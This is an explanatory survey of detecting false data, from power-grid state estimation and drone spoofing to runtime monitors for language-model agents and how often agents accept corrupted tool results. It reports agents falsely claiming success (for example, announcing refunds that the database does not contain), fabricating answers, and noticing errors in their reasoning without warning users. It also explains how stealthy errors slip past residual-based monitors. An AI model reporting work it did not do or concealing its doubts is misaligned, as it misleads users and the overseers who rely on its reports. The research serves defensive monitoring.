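If meter A is wrong and shows 13, the readings no longer add up. A least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, estimates the flows as 12, 19 and 31. The residuals are 1, 1 and −1, so the check detects a fault but can't identify which meter is wrong. If meter C is also wrong and shows 33, then 13 + 20 = 33, every residual is zero, and the check detects no fault, even though the estimate for pipe A is now further from the truth than before.

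Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. (Michael Reiter, the third author, is not the Reiter of the diagnosis procedure.) A control center estimates the state of a grid from its meters, using the linear model

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of readings (no longer the chi-squared score), x is the unknown state, e is the noise, and each row of the matrix H gives what one meter should show for any state. The least-squares estimate is x̂ and the residual is z − Hx̂. Now add an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state. The new readings are exactly what the meters would have shown, noise included, if the state had been x + c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

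(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The error cancels out, however large c is. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) expresses this as SH = 0, where S is the matrix that turns readings into residuals. A lower threshold, a cumulative sum or a test of signs can't help, because they all use the residuals, which haven't changed. A check on how fast the estimated state changes might still catch a sudden jump, but it could miss a slow drift.

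Before this result, grid engineers assumed that bad readings usually produce large residuals. That still holds for most accidents, because a single broken meter rarely produces an error that fits the whole model. To create such an error deliberately, an attacker must know the grid's configuration and control the right meters, which Liu, Ning and Reiter call strong requirements. They discuss further practical obstacles in the journal version, *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (2011).

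The proof uses a simplified linear model, but the problem remains in a more realistic one. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe it geometrically. The sets of readings that the laws of power flow allow form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from it. An error that moves the readings along the surface doesn't change that distance. Any test of consistency with the model therefore has this limit, whatever software runs it.

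### Protected and independent measurements

One defence is to make some of the meters tamper-proof. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a direct response to the 2009 result, shows that detecting such attacks requires protecting a set of basic measurements, which is just large enough to determine the whole state, and that protecting this set is sufficient.

In the pipe example, protecting meters A and B is enough because they determine both flows, so a false reading on C will not equal their sum. Protecting only C would not be enough, because errors of +3 on A and −3 on B leave the total unchanged. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) gives the condition in matrix form. If Hₚ holds the rows of H for the protected meters, a hidden error must satisfy Hₚc = 0. When those meters determine the state, the only solution is c =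 0, so no error can stay hidden. A system with n unknowns therefore needs at least n protected meters.

Another defense is to measure part of the state directly with different equipment. Phasor measurement units do this for power grids, using GPS time to measure voltages at different places simultaneously. According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013), there were too few of them at the time to cover a whole network. They are independent of the older meters but depend on GPS, so a GPS error could affect many of them at once.

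Adding more constraints from physics helps less. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) derived constraints from the loops in a grid's wiring. On four simulated grids, these constraints separated false readings from normal ones better than methods that rely on data alone. But they work because the false readings only approximate the form Hc. An error of exactly that form satisfies every constraint contained in H, so those constraints can't detect it.

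Groups of drones have the same blind spot. A group can check the satellite positions its drones report against the distances between drones, which it measures separately by radio. If every reported position is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the distances still match. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a shared error that grew slowly, and the distance check flagged it only 1.7% of the time. The check's false-alarm rate was 5%, so an alarm was not evidence of the error.

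A reference that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks, makes the shared error detectable again. But the reference can drift too, and if it drifts by up to γ centimetres per second, the alarm threshold has to allow for that drift over the whole flight. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the slowest detectable error grew at about 2.66γ + 1.3 centimetres per second. With a reference that drifts by 1 centimetre per second, the alarm would miss errors that grow more slowly than about 4 centimetres per second, and even with no drift it would miss those slower than about 1.3. When the references on different drones had a 10% rate of failing together, detection fell from 100% to 17%.

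Park and Yoo also separate detecting an error from recovering from it. A purpose-built monitor of each drone's own motion sensors and satellite data detected the false shift in all 20 runs at each speed tested, and raised one false alarm in ten normal runs. Such an alarm would show that the drones' positions were wrong, but not where the drones were. Trusted references on some of the drones allowed the kind of recovery that Schiaparelli lacked. After the satellite positions had drifted by about 10 metres, the group could work out the positions of the other drones with a median error of 0.39 metres.

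### Limiting the damage below the threshold

An operator can also accept that some errors will go undetected and calculate how much harm they can do. Murguia and Ruths assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the system perfectly and controls every sensor but never triggers an alarm.

Take a system with one sensor, where 90% of any error in the estimate carries over to the next step and the filter adds 30% of each residual to its estimate. Under a one-step test with a 1% false-alarm rate, an undetected residual can be at most 2.58 standard deviations. It can therefore add at most 0.3 × 2.58 = 0.77 to the error at each step. Over time the total approaches

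0.77 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.77 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7.7.

With a tightly set cumulative sum of squared residuals, a residual can't stay much above 1 without setting off the alarm, and the limit on the undetected error is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. Keeping a history of residuals more than halves the worst undetected error. Neither this test nor the one without a history gives a limit for a system that is unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, because each error can grow from one step to the next.

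These limits also hold only if the attacker never triggers an alarm. Tunga and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead trigger alarms at exactly the normal false-alarm rate, which can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the operator adds other checks. Neither test would then protect an operator who routinely dismisses alarms as false.

Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead calculate how long a system can run under undetected attack and still be safe with a given probability. In the one-sensor example, suppose the system is safe as long as the error stays below 5. Under the one-step test, the largest undetectable error reaches 4.7 after nine steps and 5.03 after ten. The operator would therefore have to restore the system to a trusted condition at least every nine steps, for example by reloading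 the control software from a secure copy. This method works without any alarm, but it requires at least one component the operator can trust.

### Performance on real equipment and testbeds

The formulas for thresholds assume that healthy residuals keep behaving as they did when the engineer measured them. This assumption is a difficulty for phones, which can check satellite positions against their own motion sensors. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a study of this check on smartphones. False alarms were rare, but the researchers expected to need a separate threshold for each device because different models contain different sensors. They did not test the method with false satellite signals, so they did not measure how often it misses them.

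Normal behavior can change even on a single system. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds: SWaT (water treatment), WADI (water distribution) and HAI (partly simulated). They scored each detector's residuals with half the chi-squared statistic and set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training data would exceed it. On later recordings from SWaT, the threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings for four of the detectors. For one of these four, normal scores rose to about 10,000 times their expected size during the recording. For the fifth detector, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, the threshold flagged 1.3% of normal readings.

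Most of those alarms came from an outdated idea of normal, and there are two obvious ways to update it. An operator can keep the scores but set the threshold from the past several hours, or can refit the mean and covariance of the residuals to recent data. Shi and colleagues tried both. For two of the detectors on SWaT, the results were:

| Detector | Attack readings flagged, moving threshold | Normal readings flagged, moving threshold | Attack readings flagged, refitted residuals | Normal readings flagged, refitted residuals |
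|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 71.1% | 3.3% | 40.2% | 4.7% |
| GDN | 16.4% | 10.4% | 35.1% | 1.3% |

The moving threshold was clearly better for NSIBF and refitting for GDN, so neither remedy is safe to apply by default. Both can also make the detector treat a fault as normal. SWaT's recording includes a ten-hour attack, and updates based on recent data partly absorbed it into the definition of normal. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent prevented this for some detectors but not others.

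They also tried updating only when scores stayed high for most of a recording. They measured success by the probability that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one, where 50% is chance. Across the 15 combinations of detector and testbed, this probability averaged 75.1% with no updates, 75.9% with updates everywhere and 80.9% with updates only where the rule was met. In the eight cases where it was not met, updating anyway always lowered the probability. The rule used the whole recording, so an operator could not have applied it in this form while the plant was running.

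On HAI, normal behavior was much steadier, but the false-alarm rate was still hard to predict. With one detector and a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings, the chi-squared score flagged 2.19% of them and caught 72.1% of attack readings. Only 935 of the 40,171 readings came from attacks, so there were about 670 correct alarms and 860 false ones. The detector's original scoring rule flagged 0.51% of normal readings, close to the intended rate, and produced about 200 false alarms, but it caught only 38.4% of attack readings.

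## Monitors that watch an agent's tool results and steps

A program can use equations to predict the next level of a water tank, but no equation predicts the next input to a language-model agent, which is mostly text such as search results, database rows and error messages. Developers can still write some rules for these inputs. For example, a tool returns results in a known format, a total has to equal the sum of its parts, and a refund that went through should appear in the database. Ordinary code can check all of these rules without a statistical threshold. Where no such rule exists, a monitor can learn from past runs what a normal step looks like and raise an alarm when a step differs too much.

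*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same runs. The study has one author, and most of its agents ran on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its numbers may not hold for stronger agents.

### Checking the shape of a result

Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool can publish a schema that lists the fields in its results and the type of value in each. The server must return results that match the schema, and the agent's side should check them again. In an example from the protocol's *structured output* documentation, a tool returns temperatures for several cities, and its schema requires a number for each. A reply of "unavailable" for London would fail the check, but 162 instead of 16.2 would pass because the schema sets no range.

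Dubey's shape check tests whether a result matches any form its tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 runs without a failure. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had deliberately corrupted the material the agent was working from, and 44% of the runs with an injected loop. It missed every other kind of injected failure. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the start of the failure.

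An early alarm is useful because the agent has had little time to build on the bad result. *ToolGate* (2026) goes further by adding a result to the agent's record of the task only if it meets the tool's written postcondition, so the agent can't use a result that fails the check. If a result fails, the program tries another suitable tool, and it reports failure if none works.

A value can be well-formed but wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) let agents write their first tool call, then swapped one argument for another valid value, such as Manchester for London. The tool returned a correctly formed report for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the swap raised the rate of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Shape checks cannot catch this error. Gurram scored the runs with a program that can, because it compares the executed call with the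 user's request. A rule-based monitor that Gurram tried during the runs reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, and did no better than withholding them at random.

### Recomputing the answer

Many answers depend on arithmetic over tool results, and a program can repeat that arithmetic. Dubey's recomputation check recalculates a run's stated total from the results the agent received. A separate coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required.

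Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a monitor around similar checks in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, which is separate from the *When Tools Fail* benchmark. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set up one of nine types of tool failure in each of 2,100 runs. Without a monitor, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%. In the rest, they reported a problem or gave no result.

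An early version of the monitor simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The final version does as much as possible in code:

1. Grounding: the program extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them is there, it vetoes the answer.
2. Restating: if the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result again.
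3. Recomputation: for a sum, average or count, the program repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. It does this before issuing a grounding veto, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. Drift: a language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

A veto comes with an instruction, and the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer. After an error appears in a run, a language model stronger than any of the agents also reviews each step and can send advice.

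With this monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and wrong or unsupported ones fell to 10.8%. Without the drift check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks. The recomputation step also made errors. For example, when a task asked for a converted total, it sometimes misidentified which figure to calculate and vetoed a correct answer.

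### Reading the state back

An agent can't be sure from a tool's reply, even an error message, whether an action took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests this. For example, an agent books a train and the tool replies that the booking is "pending". In one version of the task the booking has gone through, so an agent that tries again ends up with two tickets. In the other it hasn't, so an agent that stops has none. Looking up the booking before deciding changes nothing and works in both versions.

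Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put this lookup in a program around the tool. After a timeout or another ambiguous reply, the program reads the state of the outside system and decides whether the action took effect:

- If it did, the program reports success and does not retry.
- If it didn't, the program repeats the action with the same identifying key, so that a server that supports such keys can discard a duplicate.
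- If the state is inconclusive, the program waits and looks again.

The test has to cover everything the action should have changed. For an invoice, it must check that the row exists and holds the right invoice number and amount, because a test for the row alone would pass even if the record were half-written.

Mansoor and colleagues compared this program with an agent that simply retried, on two simulated tasks with 25 runs per setting. With frequent faults, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on the first task, activating a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% on the second. Success on the first task rose from 64% to 100%. A separate comparison on that task suggests that checking the state matters more than retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 72% for one that checked and then retried and about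 58% for one that retried without checking.

The lookup can also return old information, because some databases take a while to show a change. A program may then find no sign of an action that succeeded and repeat it. This probably accounts for some of the remaining duplicates.

*StateAct* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole task. When the agent declares the task finished, a separate checker receives the task's wording and access to the machine, with editing functions blocked, but none of the agent's messages or reasons. The checker has to find the actual file or record named in the task, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent can be sent back up to three times.

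There is good evidence for withholding the agent's account of its work from the monitor. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success, such as announcing a refund that the database does not contain. Advani asked five language models to judge a sample of the runs, using several prompts. The best combination of model and prompt gave a false success a higher suspicion score than a real one only 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise that figure. The judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whether or not the agent had done the work.

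### Learning what a normal run looks like

Exact checks cover only what a developer thought to write down. Dubey's statistical monitor instead learns from healthy runs. Like the monitors for pumps and power grids, it makes a prediction, calculates the residual and compares it with a threshold.

1. Record. The basic version turns each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarize the text, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and the other seven cover the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and any error.
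2. Predict. A neural network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Most of the network is random and stays fixed. Only its output layer learns from healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.
3. Accumulate. The program divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs and squares the largest. It keeps a separate cumulative sum, as described for physical sensors, for each of three channels: text, uncertainty and actions. The monitor's score is the largest of the three sums.
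4. Set the threshold. The program scores a second set of healthy runs and notes the highest score in each. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, the threshold is the level that 5% of these highest scores exceed.

Each channel has its own sum because averaging all 43 numbers could hide a change in the four uncertainty numbers. The threshold in the fourth step also limits false alarms per run, so they don't add up with every step.

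The text summary comes from sequences of three characters, so it reflects spelling more directly than meaning. This keeps the monitor's running time under a millisecond per step but affects which failures it can detect. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, it caught 48% to 100% of loops. Agents drifted from their goal in five of the sets, and in four of those five it caught 66% to 86% of these failures. It caught at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document, and 5% to 50% of cases with malformed data. After Dubey added nine numbers about the content of tool results, such as how much a result differs from the query, detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59%.

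A cumulative sum also needs several steps to build up. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that has no memory and measures how far each step is from normal. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, the monitor with memory caught 40 percentage points more failures. With three steps or fewer, its advantage was only 9 points. This weakness was serious on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection in which 61% of failures ended within three steps. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor with memory caught 4.8% of the failures there, about as many as random alarms at that rate would.

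### Moving a monitor to another agent

The statistical monitor's calibration applies only to the system it was fitted to. Dubey fitted the monitor to an agent running on the model Qwen2.5, then used it on an agent running on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. The probability that a random failed run scored higher than a random healthy one was 52.7%, close to chance. After Dubey refitted the monitor to healthy runs from the Llama agent, that probability rose to 88.5%. The failures were therefore detectable, and the old calibration had caused the poor results, as with the water-treatment recordings.

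A monitor can become less accurate when the other party to a conversation changes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far the text of a customer-service run was from the text of successful runs. This distance separated failures from successes 80.5% of the time when one model played the customer, but 54.7% of the time when another did. A monitor that used the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside its neural network, stayed at about 80% in both cases. Operators can use the activation monitor only if they have access to the model itself.

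Naagarajan and Streif also warn that a monitor can score well by detecting something trivial, such as the length of a run. Failed runs are often longer, and on their main set of runs the number of steps alone scored 71.6%, compared with 78.7% for the internal activations. Their activation monitor would produce mostly false alarms where failures are rare. If it raised false alarms on 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct when 5% of runs failed, and only 6% when 1% failed.

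### Exact checks against the statistical monitor

Dubey's direct comparison used the same runs and the same definition of failure for both methods:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputation and coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The checks and the monitor differ mainly in their false alarms. The checks raised none in 63 runs, so their true rate could still be as high as about 5%, but that is well below the monitor's 17%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which may have made the checks look better than they were, so he collected another 120 runs and applied the checks unchanged. Recomputation caught 54% of the new failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On a Llama agent, the checks caught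 all 110 failures and raised no false alarms, though only ten of the runs were healthy.

These tasks suit exact checks unusually well because each has a total to recompute and a known list of calls the agent must make. A request to find out why sales fell last year has neither, so a developer would have to rely more on the statistical monitor or a model judge. Where a task allows an exact check, the comparison gives little reason to use a statistical monitor instead.

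### Going back after an alarm

Dubey also tested whether an alarm could help an agent correct its mistakes, by taking 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and restarting each from the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Since a second attempt can succeed by luck, the control was a rerun with no extra information, which corrected 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving any values, corrected 45%.

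Across all 120 runs in that set, success rose from 52% to 73%. The reruns broke no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any. Giving the agent the detailed finding rescued only 36% of the 55 cases, even though the hint contained the correct total in 26 of them. The difference between 36% and 45% may be chance, but there is no sign that supplying the answer helped more than pointing to the error.

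Rerunning can't repair a broken tool, which will return the same bad result. In a smaller live test, retrying fixed only one type of failure, drift from the goal, and did so in four of five runs. It didn't fix loops, but the alarm ended those runs after 10 steps instead of 30. Restoring an earlier point in the conversation doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment, so this kind of repair is safest while the agent is only gathering information.

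### Trajectory Guard and TrajAD

Some monitors learn to assess a whole sequence of steps. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 good plans. One part of the network learns to place each plan close to its own task and far from other tasks. Another part compresses the sequence of steps and reconstructs it, on the assumption that a badly ordered plan will be harder to reconstruct. The combination is meant to catch both a sensible plan for the wrong task and a muddled plan for the right one. In one test case, a plan for a customer's phone contract contains the extra step "Search for new applications to download", which is harmless on its own but out of place in that plan.

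Trajectory Guard had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on two test collections. F1 combines the share of bad plans caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. The results imply false alarms on roughly 4% to 10% of good plans. On two outside collections of failures, it caught 86% and 92%, but those collections contained no good runs, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while the model judges take more than half a second. Its F1 falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, because it compresses every plan to the same size.

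GPT-5 generated the bad plans in the first two collections by inserting one to three wrong steps. Advani also used generated anomalies to choose the alarm threshold. The high F1 may therefore partly reflect how GPT-5 writes wrong steps, and natural errors could be harder to spot.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on both good and bad runs to classify a run as normal or abnormal and, if it is abnormal, to locate the first error. To make the bad runs, they inserted an error into a copy of each of about 32,000 good runs and had a language model continue from there. The errors include faulty reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on with a task that is finished or impossible.

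Locating the faulty step matters for repair, because an agent that goes back to a point after the error will keep the error. TrajAD identified the exact step in 53.75% of cases, while untrained models of similar or twice the size did so in less than 10%. The gap in detection was much smaller, with an F1 of 81.8% for TrajAD and 70.4% for the best untrained model. When the team left one type of task out of the training, detection on that type barely changed, but exact localization fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The team designed TrajAD to trigger a rollback and retry, but they measured only detection and localization, not how many runs would succeed after a retry.

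A threshold can also trigger the alarm at the wrong step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which uses a monitor trained on successful runs, describes a failure that began at step 5. The score for that step fell just short of the threshold, so the alarm came at step 6. An agent that undid only step 6 would have restarted with the original error still in place.

### What judges and statistical monitors miss

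A model judge reads the task and the steps as text, so it can detect that an agent asked to compare flights has started planning a hotel stay. A statistical monitor can't interpret their meaning. If the agent drifts slowly, each step is close to the prediction based on the previous ones, so the residuals stay small. Dubey found that every monitor that relied on single-step surprise missed slow drift.

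A statistical monitor can do better than a judge at catching corrupted material. Garbled text changes the numbers that the monitor records, while a judge may mistake it for an untidy but genuine tool result. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same set of runs. That score was specific to this set, since the monitor did poorly with wrong documents elsewhere.

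Judges also did well on Trajectory Guard's tests, where the best scored 0.95 and slightly beat Trajectory Guard itself. The judges in Advani's other study did much worse, probably because the text shows when a step doesn't belong in a plan but not when a refund is missing, if the agent says it has issued one. When each method in that study flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled runs found 72% of the false successes, and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

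Each method caught some false successes that the other missed, but combining them helped only slightly. The probability of ranking a false success above a real one rose from 83.4% with the classifier alone to 85.5% with both. Neither method checks the database, though doing so would settle most such cases.

### Wrong values that look right

Suppose a tool returns three sales figures as 12, 15 and 20, when the second should be 25. The agent reports a total of 47. The data has the right shape, every value is in range, and recomputing the total also gives 47, though the true total is 57. The error leaves no discrepancy to detect, like the false meter readings that fit the model of a power grid. Dubey accepts that catching a wrong but well-formed number requires a reference outside the record of the run.

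Missing data causes the same problem. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, a truncated file contained half of the rows, and the agent reported their total as $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recomputing the total from the same rows would give the same wrong answer. For this type of fault, the full monitor reduced wrong or unsupported answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the drift check did not reduce them at all. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because a truncated result shows no error to trigger its review of the steps. Checking the file against a record of its expected row count would reveal the missing rows.

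In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a tool reports that Store A had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the figure belongs to Store B. Because the amount itself is correct, only evidence that connects it to the store, such as the original sales table, can reveal the error. Tao and Yin left the source tables intact when they altered the tool results. In all 119 tasks where their standard test produced a misleading result, a script could recover the right answer from the raw data.

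When there is no original table to consult, a second source may help. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) suggests checking an agent's claims against independent services. In its example, the agent reports a share price of $150 and a finance service reports $148.50. As with two sensors, the comparison needs a threshold and doesn't show which price is wrong.

A second source can also have the same fault as the first. In some of Tao and Yin's tests, later tool calls could be corrupted too, and agents sometimes checked a wrong answer, received more bad evidence and kept the answer. Asking the same tool again can correct for a temporary fault, but if the fault persists, the second reply may match the first.

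## Whether agents notice and act on implausible results

An agent without a second source can still compare a result with what its model has learned. For example, a model that can multiply doesn't have to accept a faulty calculator's answer, and one that has learned that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth doesn't have to accept a search result that names another animal.

To use that knowledge, the agent needs three separate abilities: noticing the conflict, telling the user about it, and changing what it does. For example, it could work out the speed implied by the location log and still report both places without comment. Experiments from 2026 give some evidence on each ability, and agents often noticed a conflict without mentioning it or acting on it.

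### How often agents accept a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS' OVERRELIANCE ON UNRELIABLE TOOLS*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarizes documents, and a program that runs code. They let each agent make its own tool calls, then changed the part of the output that mattered for the answer. The adoption rate is the share of runs with wrong tool output in which the wrong content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

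The web search test used 418 factual questions and three kinds of wrong answer. The examples use the question "Who is the chancellor of Germany?"

| Wrong answer in the search results | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Correct answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented name, or an extreme number or date | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

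Implausibility clearly helps agents reject answers, since they rejected most of the unrelated ones. An agent can tell that a number isn't a chancellor without knowing any politics. An invented name is harder to reject because it could belong to someone the agent hasn't heard of. The last row also includes impossible values, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971, so 36.9% doesn't measure how often agents accept an impossible number.

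The test made the wrong answers hard to detect. A language model rewrote the search results so that the wrong answer fitted the surrounding text, and it kept the websites' domain names. It also used the same wrong answer in every search for a given question, so searching again only added support for the error.

Trusting a search over memory is also often right, because a model's knowledge ends with its training data. It is therefore reasonable that models adopted plausible errors more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). But the override rate was similar for both, at 56.1% for quickly changing facts and 53.9% for unchanging ones. All 14 models named Laika correctly without a search, an answer that no recent news could have changed, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose 1949 flight never reached orbit, after seeing the altered results.

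Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test of plausible search errors on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the errors and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The test used only 90 questions, each run once, so the differences between the four models mean little. It did not include implausible answers, and stronger models have appeared since.

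When using the summarizing tool, agents passed on 40.1% of false claims that had replaced a main point. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention, which the title alone makes doubtful. Agents passed on 24.0% of the false claims for papers older than the models' training data and 55.4% for newer papers, where they had little to compare the summary with.

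### Wrong numbers and reversed signs

The code tool is a better test of judgement, because an agent needs only arithmetic to catch the error. Yang and colleagues set 300 problems and multiplied or divided every number in the tool's output by a fixed factor. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. Agents adopted 35.5% of the results when the factor corresponded to an error of 1% to 100%, and 24.5% when it corresponded to one of 101% to 10,000%.

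The product of 512.4 and 318.7 is 163,301.88. If the tool multiplied this by 1.5, it would return 244,952.82, or −244,952.82 if it also reversed the sign. The negative result is impossible because the product of two positive numbers is positive. Noticing that the positive result is wrong takes at least a rough estimate, such as 500 × 300 = 150,000. In the condition with smaller errors, agents adopted 56.3% of results with the right sign and 14.7% of results with the wrong sign.

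The models also adopted fewer of the smaller errors in addition (13.0%) than in logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to estimate. But a lack of skill explains only part of these adoptions, since the models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share on their own, 93.6% and 94.0%. Yet GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% of the smaller errors, including 43.8% of those with the wrong sign, while Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% and none with the wrong sign.

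Errors also compound when a task needs two tools. In one test, six models had to look up a literary fact, match it to a value in a table and do a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models got at least 98% of the answers right. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the summarizing tool and 19.8% with web search.

### When a tool is worse than none

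A bad tool can make an agent's answers worse. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with the same instructions and changed only what the tool returned: accurate evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the HotpotQA score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

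| Task and model | Accurate returns | No evidence | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

An agent with no evidence had to answer from memory, and it did much better than one with misleading evidence. The misleading evidence probably hurt only partly because the agent believed it. In the search tests, the misleading results were passages from the wrong pages, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps. Many runs may have ended while the agent was still looking for evidence.

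One bad result did much less damage if the later ones were accurate. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA when only the first search returned misleading results, not far below its score when all the results were accurate. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may stop using a bad tool sooner. Comparing an agent's score with its score when given no evidence is still useful for any agent, because it shows whether the agent would have done better to ignore the tool.

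### Registering a conflict

An agent that adopts a wrong result may have missed the error or noticed it and carried on. Yang and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that noticing is common, at least in arithmetic.

When six models received the same wrong numbers presented as information from the user instead of as output from the code tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could therefore recognize or avoid the errors, but did so mostly when the numbers didn't come from a tool. The comparison is imperfect because agents in the tool condition were also instructed to use the tool.

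Agents with a faulty tool also called it more often, which suggests that some of them suspected a problem. The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen models whose full written reasoning is available. When the smaller model answered with the code tool's wrong number, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of those runs and included the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%.

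The GPT models tested mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% and 13.8% of such runs. However, OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning, which can leave out a passing doubt. The label "conflict" was also broad enough to include remarks about rounding or formatting. These figures cover only runs that ended with the wrong number, so they exclude every run in which an agent noticed the error and corrected it. They show that noticing an error is often not enough to correct it, but they don't show how often noticing helps.

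Another method is to examine a model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of three open-weight models just after the first return from the code tool. The probes scored a randomly chosen corrupted return higher than a randomly chosen correct one in 99.3% to 100% of comparisons, so the activations contained enough information to separate the two almost perfectly.

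The probe finding makes it harder to attribute the models' adoption of wrong results to a lack of information inside them. It doesn't show that the models could use that information in their answers, because a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. The probe may also rely on something superficial, such as an unusual number of decimal places.

### Telling the user

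Agents rarely told users about their doubts. Across web search and the code tool, Yang and colleagues found that 1,085 of 25,659 final answers containing a wrong result (4.2%) included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of these warnings. It warned the user in 53.3% of its wrong search answers. Without it, the overall rate was 1.5%.

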